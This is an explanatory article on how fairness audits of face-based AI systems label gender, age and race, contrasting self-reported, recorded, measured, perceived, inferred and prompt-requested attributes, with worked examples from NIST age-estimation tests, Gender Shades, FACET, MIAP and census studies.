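# Perceived and ground-truth demographic attributes in fairness audits of face-based AI systems

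## What a demographic label on a face records

A fairness audit tests whether a system treats, serves or depicts demographic groups differently. Auditors often test face-based AI systems, including face recognisers, which match a picture to a known person; gender classifiers; age estimators; and image generators, which make pictures from a written description called a prompt. To compare groups, an auditor first needs a label for each face's gender, age, and ethnicity or skin tone. Sometimes the person pictured supplied the label, but more often another person or a program assigned it from the picture.

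### Two kinds of audit

A performance audit compares a system's error rates between groups of real people. *Facial Recognition Technologies*, by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (2025), reports an audit of the software British police use to search the Police National Database. The 401 test subjects had defined their own ethnicity and gender. The testers searched a set of about 180,000 images for people who were not in it, so any match above a chosen similarity threshold was false. At a threshold of 0.8, 0.04% of searches for White subjects returned a false match, compared with 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At 0.9, there were no false matches. Under the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), testers can state a gap as a difference or a ratio. At the 0.8 threshold, the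 difference between Black and White subjects is about 5.5 percentage points, which sounds modest, but the ratio is well over 100.

A composition audit counts which groups appear in a dataset or in a generator's images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 8,100 generated pictures of people in various occupations, and a classifier labeled 76.4% of them male. The pictures don't show real people, so nobody could be asked their gender.

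In the police test, ethnicity labels determined how the searches were grouped, while false matches were observed separately. The count of generated pictures depends entirely on the labels, so a classifier that labelled the faces differently would have produced a different percentage.

### Six kinds of label

Imagine the official portrait of a Brazilian city councillor, and next to it a portrait from an image generator.

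The councillor describes herself as a woman, 48 years old and *parda*, a Brazilian census category with no exact English equivalent. These are self-reported attributes. Her electoral court file contains recorded attributes, which can differ from what she says now. For example, she may have registered as white some years ago. The two kinds overlap a good deal in practice. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built a face recognition benchmark from videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, using the race or colour that each had declared for the official election records. They warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what a politician declares. These entries are self-reports, but they were made to a particular institution for a particular purpose. In other files, a clerk or police officer enters the attribute instead.

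If a colorimeter measures the colour of light reflected from the councillor's skin, the reading is a measured attribute. It has to be taken from her skin rather than a photograph, because the colours in a photograph also depend on the lighting and the camera.

If annotators see only a portrait and label the person in it a white woman of about 40, they are recording perceived attributes. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), Meta's benchmark of 32,000 images, calls its labels "perceived gender presentation", "perceived age group" and "perceived skin tone".

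A classifier or vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) produces an inferred attribute. FairFace, a widely used classifier, might return "female, 40–49, Latino" because it has no *parda* option. If a classifier was trained on annotators' labels, its output approximates a perceived attribute and reproduces the annotators' labeling habits.

Only the generated portrait has a requested attribute, which is whatever the prompt told the generator to depict.

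| Label | Source | Councillor's photograph | Generated portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | The person's own statement | Woman, 48, *parda* | Does not exist |
| Recorded | An official or administrative file | Woman, 48, white | Does not exist |
| Measured | An instrument | Skin lightness of 58 out of 100 | Does not exist |
| Perceived | A human viewer's judgement | Woman, about 40, white | Woman, about 35, white |
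| Inferred | A program's output | Female, 40–49, Latino | Female, 30–39, Latino |
| Requested | The prompt | Does not exist | Woman, 48, mixed-race Brazilian |

Nobody sat for a generated portrait, so there is no one to report an identity, no personal record to consult and no skin to measure. Further research cannot supply this information. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) therefore treats its gender counts as measures of how a generator encodes gender visually, not of the gender identity of anyone depicted.

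Some auditors use the attribute requested in the prompt as the ground truth for a generated face. To test three classifiers, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used 1,832 faces generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and treated the prompted attribute as the true demographic, "known for certain". FairFace's labels matched the prompt on race about 95% of the time and on gender more than 99%. This result is useful for judging whether the classifier labels the generator's depictions of Black women as Black women. It is not evidence of how often the classifier is right about real people, and a mismatch could equally mean that the generator failed to follow the prompt.

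"Ground truth" means the label that an auditor treats as correct. The term is ambiguous until the auditor names the target attribute, the one that the audit's question is about. The councillor's file is ground truth for what she declared to the court, but not for how voters see her.

### Reliability and validity

Labelling is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if that answer matches the target attribute. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these two concepts into the fairness literature from the social sciences, and quotes a short version of them as "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?"

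Annotators can easily agree on a label that is wrong. Suppose an auditor wants to compare an age estimator's errors on people under 25 with its errors on everyone else, and three annotators sort 100 portraits into the two groups. They agree on every portrait, but birth certificates show that eight of the people they placed under 25 are between 27 and 31. Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, is at its maximum of 1.00 even though eight labels are wrong. A fourth annotator who judged faces the same way would not have exposed the errors, because kappa compares annotators' labels with one another and not with birth dates. The same labels would have been fine if the auditor had wanted to know who *looks* under 25.

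Two annotators agreed perfectly (kappa = 1.00) on the perceived gender and age group of faces in *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of generated faces showing pain for research on dementia care. The prompts had asked for people aged 20 to 35 or 75 to 93, and the forty-year gap must have made the age groups easier to tell apart. Because the faces are synthetic, they have no true age against which to check the labels. The agreement on age shows only that viewers can distinguish the young faces from the old ones, which is what the dataset needed.

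Agreement between classifiers calls for the same caution. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* also reports that its three classifiers agreed closely, with pairwise kappas from 0.85 to 1.00, and counts this as an independent check. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can give a false sense of security. Their example is a set of reoffending risk scores that agree because they all rely on arrests, and so share the same flaw. Three classifiers that all rely on surface appearance have much the same problem if they are meant to measure anything other than appearance.

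Self-reports have validity problems too. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that men on dating websites overstate their height more often, and by more, than women do. People can also misstate their age, which a birth certificate can correct, but it is much harder to see what document could correct someone about their gender identity.

### Why an image yields only a perceived label

The argument on which the rest of this subject turns has three premises and a conclusion:

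1. Gender identity, ethnic identity and date of birth are facts about a person.
2. An image carries only appearance, meaning how the person looked to one camera at one moment.
3. Appearance does not fix those facts. Two people can look alike and differ in every one of them.
4. So a label that somebody makes from the image alone records how the person looks to them. It is a perceived label, whatever the dataset's column heading.

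The case for separating perceived from ground-truth attributes rests mainly on the claim that appearance does not determine a person's actual age, ethnicity or gender. This is hardly controversial for age, since people born ten years apart can look the same age. For ethnicity, Diano and colleagues point out that two people of the same descent may legitimately declare different categories under the Brazilian classification. For gender, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large collection of web images, accepts that images can reveal only perceived gender and adds that visual cues are generally inadequate for recognising non-binary people. Annotators rarely try to do so, and fewer than 1% of the perceived gender labels in *FACET* are non-binary.

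Sony AI applied this argument when it built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people who reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), quality checkers could replace a subject's answer about *apparent* skin tone or hair colour if the photograph seemed to contradict it. For many other self-reports, they looked only for systematic errors because they could not validate the answers from the photograph. The datasheet also lists natural and apparent skin tone as separate entries.

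The conclusion applies only to labels based on the face alone. A label that also draws on a caption, name or biography uses information that the face lacks, so it is no longer purely perceived. Perceived labels are still evidence about how people look, which is what some audits are meant to measure, and the argument does not imply that they are false or useless.

One could object that it is pedantic to call the label a guess, because appearance predicts identity very well on average. Most people whom a stranger takes for a woman are women, and published accuracy figures look reassuring. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites 94% accuracy on gender for FairFace and 97% for DeepFace, another common classifier.

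The objection is partly right, but its strength depends on how often appearance matches identity, which only a comparison with self-reports can show. The self-reports have to come from the population under audit, because hairstyles, clothing, age mix and ethnic categories vary between populations. Many published accuracy figures don't rest on such a comparison. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the 96% agreement behind the gender counts came from one author who looked at 50 of the images and compared that reading with the classifier's, which checks an inferred label against a perceived one. An auditor who has self-reports for a proper sample can measure how good the guesses are and use them accordingly, but this still requires self-reports, which are scarce. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that most fairness research on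 computer vision reuses datasets without them, which leads researchers to guess race and gender from images. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds that this confines the measurement of bias to attributes that seem visible.

A high average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose that 2% of a population is non-binary, and that a gender classifier with only two options, male and female, labels everyone else correctly. It is 98% accurate but wrong about every non-binary person. Race labels have uneven errors too: *Unmasking LAION-5B* reports that even on its own benchmark, FairFace is 93.7% accurate for White faces and 75.4% accurate for non-White faces. Because an audit compares groups, errors that differ between groups distort its results more than the average suggests.

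### *Gender Shades* and the labels it left behind

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit in this field, was more careful about its labels than many later audits. It tested whether commercial gender classifiers worked equally well on darker and lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru first audited the composition of two existing face benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They therefore assembled their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

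Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each parliamentarian's gender and skin type. For gender they used the person's name, titles and prefixes such as Mr or Ms, as well as the photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru describe the gender labels as marking people "perceived as women or men", although the labels were based on more than appearance. For skin type they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types. Dermatologists use it to judge the risk of skin cancer, and later researchers criticised it as a poor fit for darker skin. A dermatologist decided the definitive types. Skin type was judged from photographs, without an instrument or questionnaire, and Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker" partly to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type.

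They then ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall accuracy lay between 87.9% and 93.7%. The error rates by group were:

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

To check whether the European portraits were simply better photographs, Gender Shades repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the pictures were of consistent quality and the range of skin types was widest. Darker women again had by far the highest error rates. Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain gaps this large, particularly as names and titles supported the gender labels.

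*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that after the *Gender Shades* audit, the companies concerned updated their systems and substantially narrowed the gaps, as a follow-up audit showed in 2019. The audit also changed how researchers label faces. Buolamwini and Gebru had argued that skin type is a more precise label than race for a visual system, because racial categories shift between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett and colleagues (2023) call *Gender Shades* one of the first works to use skin-tone annotations to evaluate commercial face recognition, and they describe growing use of such annotations since. They reviewed 50 papers that annotated skin tone, most of them published after it, and found the annotation process ambiguous in 41, including *Gender Shades* itself. Of these, 34 had no analysis of uncertainty, and seven did not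 make clear who the annotators were.

Later audits stopped using names and titles. A generated face has neither, and few auditors would try to look them up for every face in a web-scale collection. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of image-generator audits, describes automated audits in which pretrained tools label the images in bulk. *Unmasking LAION-5B* used the same method on photographs of real people, running FairFace and DeepFace on each detected face and taking age, race and gender from their output.

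## Gender and age: what a photograph can show

A photograph does not show a person's date of birth or the gender they identify as, so an auditor can only guess their age and gender identity from it. The auditor can check the guess about age against a birth certificate, but has to ask the person about their gender identity.

### Identity, pronouns, legal sex and presentation

"Gender" in an audit can mean several things. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both, neither or something else. Pronouns are the words a person wants others to use for them. They usually follow identity, but two people with the same identity can choose different pronouns, so those that FHIBE's subjects reported are an imperfect record of their gender. Legal sex is a recorded attribute, the entry on a passport or birth certificate, and it can be out of date or limited to the options the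 issuing country offers. Gender presentation is a person's outward appearance, including clothes, hair and makeup, and it is the only one of the four that a photograph can show.

A non-binary person might go by "she" or "they", have an F in their passport, and wear short hair and a man's suit to work. Four careful people could record this person's gender as "non-binary", "she/they", "female" and "masculine", and all four could be right, because they would be recording identity, pronouns, legal gender and appearance respectively.

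How a person intends to present may differ from how a viewer perceives them. An annotator in another country or of another generation, for example, could interpret the same suit differently. Labels in image datasets record the viewer's perception.

### How MIAP and FACET word the question

MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People) is a set of labels for 100,000 photographs from Open Images, Google's collection of about nine million. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MIAP, explains that the older Open Images labels had left many people out. Annotators had drawn boxes around the things in each picture, using the most specific tags available. If a training photograph carried the tags "person" and "woman", they boxed the women and skipped everyone else, including men and anyone whose gender they couldn't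 place.

MIAP's annotators boxed every person, which added missing boxes to about 30% of the images. Those images were more strongly associated with feminine labels than with masculine ones. Schumann and colleagues suggest that English usage may be partly responsible, since "girl" can mean an adult woman while "boy" usually means a child. One annotator might box every woman in a photograph tagged "girl", and another only the children.

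For each person, the annotators then chose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". Their instructions were to consider the person's whole appearance and to remember that norms vary between cultures and change over time. A person can present as masculine while wearing jewellery, for example, or as feminine with short hair. Annotators could pick a gender label even when the face was hidden, and "unknown" was for pictures with too little information to judge. They chose "unknown" for about 180,000 of the 454,000 people, or 40%.

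MIAP has no non-binary option. Schumann and colleagues argue that nobody can label gender identity from an image, and that researchers should use it only when people can report it themselves. They also oppose building gender classifiers from the labels. In the released data, they set gender presentation to "unknown" for everyone annotators had labelled as young.

Gustafson and colleagues asked FACET's annotators whether each person had more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male attributes, or attributes outside the gender binary, and let them answer that they couldn't tell. The team's reasoning was close to that behind MIAP, but it was also concerned that guessing gender can harm people who are misgendered. The team would have preferred self-identification, but it was labelling existing photographs of strangers. It collected several judgements per person only for skin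 tone, so the gender labels don't show how often annotators would have disagreed.

This careful wording is easily dropped. FACET's summary of its labels lists the third group as "non-binary", which usually names an identity, although the annotators judged only how people looked.

Presentation labels still suit some audits. Meta built FACET partly to test whether vision models recognise what people are doing. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when they looked stereotypically female, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked stereotypically male. CLIP's only information about each person came from the picture, so it makes sense to compare people by how they look in it. But the labels can't show whether CLIP does worse on non-binary dancers.

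### Why non-binary people almost disappear

FACET covers about 50,000 people. Annotators labelled roughly 33,000 as more stereotypically male and 10,000 as more stereotypically female, and could not tell for about 6,000. They placed 95 people, about 0.2%, outside the binary.

The number is so small mainly because non-binary people have no particular look. Many have hair and clothes that annotators will read as male or female, so the audit counts them as men or women. Some of the people annotators place outside the binary will be men and women with an unusual style.

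Suppose 500 of the 50,000 people in a dataset are non-binary. Annotators label one in ten of them as non-binary, along with one in a thousand of everyone else. The group labeled non-binary has about 100 people, only half of whom are non-binary. The other 450 non-binary people are labeled male or female and make up less than 1% of those two groups combined. If a system fails for 30% of non-binary people and 5% of everyone else, including these 450 people raises the combined error rate of the male and female groups only from 5.0% to 5.2%. The group labeled non-binary has an error rate of about 17.5%, which is far from the rate for either the non-binary people or the others in it.

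Small numbers also make comparisons difficult. Gustafson and colleagues require at least 50 examples from each group when they compare how well a model recognises an occupation or activity in two groups. FACET has 52 occupation and activity categories, and more than half of the 95 people would have to fall into the same one to allow even a single comparison.

Across all 95 people, a standard person detector drew a close-fitting box around 73 (76.8%), compared with 80.7% of the people who looked more stereotypically female and 83.1% of those who looked more stereotypically male. If the 95 are treated as a random sample, the 76.8% figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way, so its differences from the other two figures could be due to chance.

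If an annotation form has only two gender options, the audit has no non-binary group. Adding a third option gives the auditor a small group of people whose gender annotators found hard to place, which is not the same as a group of non-binary people.

### Who gets misread

Measuring how often a label matches a person's own account requires collecting both. In *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards*, Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this for fashion models as part of a study of 25 years of advertisements, magazine covers, editorials and runway shows. They used FairFace to estimate gender for models whose online profiles didn't state one. They then checked labels based on names and images against the profiles of 4,378 models whose gender was stated. The labels were 93% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that were correct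 with the share of true labels that the method found.

Fashion models are a very easy test case. They have professional profile photographs, and much of their work presumably involves looking conventionally feminine or masculine. The method being checked also used names, which can't be read from a face. The only possible answers were "man" and "woman", and some of the answers described as self-reports came from modelling agencies.

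The 93% accuracy also calls for caution because the full dataset has 13,430 women and only 1,753 men. If the validation sample had the same mix, a program that always answered "woman" would have been right 88% of the time, only five percentage points less. An accuracy of 93% still leaves about 300 models with the wrong label, and the published averages don't separate the errors on men from those on women.

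The method was also meant for models with no stated gender, who may differ from those with one. Boucherie and colleagues warn that their two categories could exclude or misclassify transgender and non-binary people.

Gender classifiers do worst on transgender and non-binary people. In 2019, Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial services on photographs grouped by gender hashtag. They measured the true positive rate, which is the share of people under a given hashtag whom the service labelled with the matching gender. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), which reviews the test, names Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft among the providers. It reports that the services performed consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary genders at all.

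Services that offer only "male" and "female" can misclassify transgender men and non-binary people for different reasons. A correct answer exists for a transgender man, and more varied training photographs might make the service more likely to give it. Both answers are wrong for a non-binary person, and adding a third wouldn't fix this, because the classifier would need some visible feature that non-binary people share and others lack.

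A hashtag is close to a self-report, but people who tag a picture with their gender may be more open about it, or present differently, than people who don't. The gap could well be larger or smaller in another population.

The direction of the gap will probably hold up, because a classifier trained on typical men and women is likely to do worst on people who look less typical. Some researchers reject inferring gender from faces at all.

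### Chronological and apparent age

Chronological age is the time since a person's birth. Apparent age is how old the person looks, which researchers usually measure by averaging several viewers' guesses. Both are in years, so subtracting chronological age from apparent age shows how far off the viewers were, and in which direction.

APPA-REAL, a dataset that Agustsson and colleagues released in 2017, gives the real and apparent ages of the people in about 7,600 photographs, with an average of about 38 guesses per apparent age. If guesses about one face have a standard deviation of five years, the average of 38 guesses has a standard error of about 0.8 years, so the apparent age is quite stable. More guesses would only give a more precise estimate of how old the person looks.

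Clapés and colleagues added labels for gender, ethnicity, makeup and expression to APPA-REAL in 2018. They found that some of these attributes were associated with consistent differences between apparent and real age. Two groups of the same real age can therefore differ in average apparent age, perhaps because one wears more makeup or smiles more in photographs. An auditor who matched the groups on apparent age could compare 30-year-olds in one with 33-year-olds in the other.

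Software has similar trouble. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated to August 2025) describes a continuing test of age estimators run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The researchers ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Average errors ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years, and the estimates were mostly too high. From one day's picture to the next, the estimates changed by about one to three years on average. In a one-minute video of one of the report's authors, the estimates shifted when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

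How much a photograph reveals about a person's age also depends on how old the person is. On visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

### A two-year error at the age of 18

A two-year error in estimated age makes little difference for most uses, but it can matter a great deal near a legal limit. Where the limit is 18, businesses that use age estimation commonly ask for other proof of age from anyone the software estimates to be under 25. Under this policy, known as Challenge 25, a 17-year-old whom the software estimates to be 25 or older is not asked for other proof.

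Suppose auditors want to know how often this happens. They have photographs of 1,200 people, 200 at each age from 15 to 20, but no birth dates, so they ask annotators to judge who is under 18. The table shows whom the auditors would count as a minor, using the rates Hanaoka and colleagues report for an algorithm from the British company Yoti.

| True age | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
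| Software's estimate is 25 or over | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Minor by date of birth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minor if everyone looks two years older | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Minor if everyone looks two years younger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The software lets through 4.1% of real minors. If the annotators judge everyone to be two years older than they are, they count 400 people aged 16 and 17 as adults, and the audit reports 1.7%. If they judge everyone to be two years younger, they count 400 adults as minors, and the audit reports 7.4%.

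Suppose annotators overestimate the ages of one ethnic group by two years and underestimate those of another by two years. The audit would find minors in the second group passing the age check more than four times as often as minors in the first, even if the software treated both groups identically. If the photographs had shown only ten-year-olds and forty-year-olds, the same bias would not have changed who counted as a minor. An audit can also miss a real problem when annotators and software overestimate the ages of the same teenagers.

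Age labels produced by software can realistically be off by an average of two years. On the Mexican visa photographs, one algorithm from the French company Idemia overestimated age by an average of 2.0 years, while one from the Portuguese company Youverse underestimated it by 2.2. Written instructions to annotators can also bias labels. MIAP's annotators sorted people into young, middle and older, and were instructed to choose the older category in borderline cases.

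### Where NIST gets true ages

NIST takes its ages from government records. Its report card, updated in May (NIST, 2026), describes the same four photo collections as the earlier report: visa photographs from US consular facilities in Mexico, US police mugshots, photographs from interviews at US immigration offices, and webcam pictures from border crossings. According to Hanaoka and colleagues, three of the collections include full dates of birth, while the mugshots include only the year of birth.

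The missing month and day matter when the question is whether someone is above or below an age threshold. Someone born in 2008 and photographed in 2026 could be anywhere from just 17 to almost 19. Mugshots are fine for measuring an average error of several years, but they can't show whether a particular person near that age was under 18.

These birth dates are recorded attributes, and some are presumably wrong. A few wrong dates among millions of photographs would barely change an average, unless they were concentrated in one group. However, NIST leaves out the race labels that accompany the mugshots because it considers them unreliable.

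Because NIST has recorded ages, it can show that an algorithm's errors differ by gender. One Yoti algorithm estimated that 11% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa were 25 or over, compared with 1.2% of 17-year-old men born there. An older algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology made this error more often for the men (76%) than for the women (39%). If annotators had supplied the ages, nobody could tell whether the software or the annotators had misjudged these teenagers.

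Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and demographic gaps were both falling among the newest age estimation algorithms. But which algorithm ranks best depends on the ages that matter most, the demographic groups, the image resolution and the threshold, according to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026).

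### People without a birth record

Hanaoka and colleagues list refugees, asylum seekers and other undocumented people among the possible subjects of age estimation. Some of them have no reliable record of birth. Each still has a true age, unlike a generated face, but the auditor may have no way to find it out, and the person may not know their date of birth either.

An age in an official file can itself be a perceived age. Suppose an official decides that a boy without papers looks about 19 and enters a matching date of birth. The entry looks like any other recorded age, but an auditor who tests an age estimator against it is comparing the software's estimate with the official's.

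NIST's error rates are only a partial guide here, because they come from people whose files contain a birth date. Even for them, the better algorithms were off by an average of two to three years on the immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 30. If a boy says he is 17 and the software estimates 19, he could easily be telling the truth.

A wide safety margin doesn't solve this either. Challenge 25 works in a shop because an adult whom the software wrongly stops can show an identity document. An asylum seeker without papers can't do this, and raising the threshold to avoid treating children as adults means treating more adults as children. An auditor can measure how a system performs on people from the same region with reliable birth records, but has to assume that the result carries over to people without them.

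## Race and ethnicity: identity, classification by others and official records

A person has one true age, even if nobody knows it, but can have several racial or ethnic labels at once. A woman may think of herself as Latina, look white to strangers, be listed as "other" on a hospital form and know of an Indigenous great-grandmother, without anyone having made a mistake. An auditor who compares ethnic groups has to choose which of these labels to use, and the choice affects who ends up in which group.

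### What "race" can refer to

In *The multiple dimensions of race*, Roth (2016) separates six aspects of race that researchers often treat as one. The table applies them to a woman in Los Angeles with a Mexican father and a white mother.

| Dimension | Meaning | Her value |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How she thinks of herself | Chicana |
| Self-classification | The boxes she ticks on a form | Latino and White, or only Latino if the form allows one |
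| Observed race | What other people take her to be | White to one colleague, Latina to another |
| Reflected race | What she believes other people take her to be | White |
| Phenotype | Her physical features | Light brown skin, straight dark hair |
| Ancestry | What she knows of her family's origins | Mexican and German |

Identity, self-classification and ancestry are self-reported attributes, and they differ from one another. Observed race is a perceived attribute. A government file may contain either a person's own answer or a clerk's impression of them, and it often doesn't indicate which.

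Roth argues that the choice of dimension can change what researchers find about inequality. For example, Feliciano (2016), in *Shades of Race*, cites research in which how others classified a person mattered more for that person's health than self-identification did. If others often see some self-identified Latinos as white, a survey that relies on self-identification will understate the health gap between Latinos and whites.

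### How often observers agree with the person

Feliciano compared strangers' judgements of race with self-identification, using about 4,700 profiles from the dating site Match.com. The daters lived in or near Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and New York, and all had identified themselves as white, Black or Latino, alone or in combination with other categories. Twenty-nine students guessed the daters' race from the photographs alone, with at least seven students judging each profile.

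*An outside view* (Porter, Liebler and Noon, 2015), a much larger study that used no photographs, linked the 2000 and 2010 US census records of 3.7 million people. A member of the person's household had answered one census. The household hadn't responded to the other, so a census worker had asked an outsider, usually a neighbour, landlord or building manager. These outsiders knew the person's full name, which gave them more information than a face alone.

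| How people identified | Agreement by strangers looking at photographs | Agreement by neighbours and other outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 97% | 94% |
| White | 92% | 98% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 80% | 86% |
| Asian | – | 88% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | – | 62% |
| Pacific Islander | – | 62% |
| Black and white | – | 36% |
| Asian and white | – | 27% |
| Pacific Islander and white | – | 24% |
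| American Indian and white | – | 8% |

For the multiracial groups, Porter and colleagues counted any answer with two or more races as agreement, even if the outsiders named the wrong ones.

Some of the low figures may reflect changes in people's own answers rather than outsiders' mistakes, since the censuses were ten years apart. American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people are among those who change their answers most often, so some outsiders may have given the answer the person would have given that year.

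The table shows how often observers recognise members of each group, but an auditor with labelled photographs needs to know what share of the people labelled Latino identify as Latino. That share depends on who is in the photographs. Suppose they show 900 people who identify as white and 100 who identify as Latino. On Feliciano's figures, an average observer would label as Latino about 80 of the Latinos and about 54 of the white people (6%). The observer would classify 91% of the 1,000 people correctly, but 40% of those labelled Latino would identify as white.

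### Latino, American Indian and Middle Eastern people

The US censuses that Porter and colleagues used treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity and asked about race separately. Outsiders reported 86% of Hispanic people as Hispanic, but their reports matched on both origin and race for only 45%. Many Americans, including many Latinos, think of Hispanic origin as a race. In *Race Signaling Features*, Ma, Koltai and colleagues (2018) treat Latino as a racial category because two-thirds of Hispanic adults in a survey they cite considered it part of their racial background. An audit that offers "Latino" as an alternative to "white" and "Black" forces a choice between categories that the census allowed people to combine.

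Outsiders reported about a quarter of American Indians as white, and 78% of people who were both American Indian and white as white only. Porter and colleagues connect this with an old norm that only someone with mostly Native ancestors is a "true" American Indian, whereas any known African ancestry has traditionally been enough for an American to be considered Black. Outsiders were more likely to report an American Indian as such in areas where many American Indians lived, but a face annotator working from a cropped photograph can't see where the person lives.

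Agreement between observers and self-identification is harder to quantify for Middle Eastern people, because the censuses had no category for them and Feliciano's sample left out anyone who had ticked only "Middle Eastern". Porter and colleagues report that in Herman's *Do You See What I Am?* (2010), college students' judgements of yearbook photographs agreed relatively poorly with self-identification for Middle Eastern people, as they did for American Indians, Asians, Hispanics and Pacific Islanders. Observers also apply the label to people who aren't Middle Eastern, including many Indians, so a group labelled Middle Eastern can include them while leaving out people who are Middle Eastern.

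### Multiracial people and the Chicago Face Database

Psychologists often use the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits with strangers' ratings of each face. Its main set shows 597 people who identified as Asian, Black, Latino or white. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020) added 88 people from the Los Angeles area who reported mixed ancestry.

Next, 499 online raters judged ten of the new faces each. The raters could choose "Biracial or Multiracial", but on average only 10% of a face's raters did. They chose Latino most often (26%), although most of the 88 people had reported some Asian and European ancestry. Black, Asian and white each received about a fifth of the answers.

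Students in Feliciano's study classified daters who identified as both Black and white as Black alone 59% of the time. The form had no multiracial box, so students who saw a dater as multiracial had to choose "other" and write something in, and some may not have bothered. Raters in the Chicago study had a multiracial box and still rarely used it, which suggests that the missing box may not fully explain Feliciano's result. Herman's observers similarly judged close to half of the multiracial adolescents they saw to be of a single race.

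A viewer's own race also affects how they classify a face. *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (Vahaba, 2023) describes research in which white viewers more often saw multiracial faces as Black, while Black viewers more often saw them as white. Auditors who hired more white annotators could therefore count more Black people in the same photographs.

Looking typical of a racial group doesn't show how attached a person is to it. Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022) found that viewers couldn't accurately predict from appearance how strongly biracial people identified with their race.

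The database also includes ratings of faces by people from other countries. For *The India Face Set*, Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2021) photographed 142 people in Delhi and asked online raters in India and the United States to judge these faces and those of 142 white Americans. Everyone photographed wore the same grey T-shirt, and the researchers edited out jewellery and religious or marital markings where they could.

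| Raters | Indian faces identified correctly | White American faces identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| In India | 80% | 59% |
| In the United States | 45% | 85% |

American raters answered "Middle Eastern" in 42% of the cases where they misclassified an Indian face. Each group of raters did well on the kind of face it knew, and neither was better on every kind of face. This is a problem for any dataset whose annotators come mostly from one country but whose faces come from many.

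### Do datasets agree on what "Asian" means?

Two datasets can both have a category called "Asian" and put different people in it. Their labels are difficult to compare directly because the datasets contain different faces. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, instead trained one classifier on each dataset and ran all the classifiers on the same photographs. A classifier learns the rules that its dataset's annotators followed, so if two classifiers label a face differently, the two sets of annotators might well have done so too.

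Khan and Fu used four datasets built or used for fairness research: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories for Black, white, Asian and South Asian people, once FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups are merged. Classifiers trained on each dataset were less accurate, on average, on the other three than on their own, although two did slightly better on particular ones. Accuracy fell from 90% to an average of 72% for the classifier trained on BFW, but only from 86% to 81% for the one trained on FairFace. These results suggest that the datasets have much in common but also differ.

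A classifier might also fail on another dataset because its training data contained no similar faces. BFW has 20,000 photographs but only 800 people. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Each classifier had a third as many photographs to learn from, so if a lack of examples were the problem, these classifiers should have agreed with one another less than classifiers trained on four different datasets. On average they agreed slightly more. Khan and Fu conclude that annotators for different datasets followed conflicting rules.

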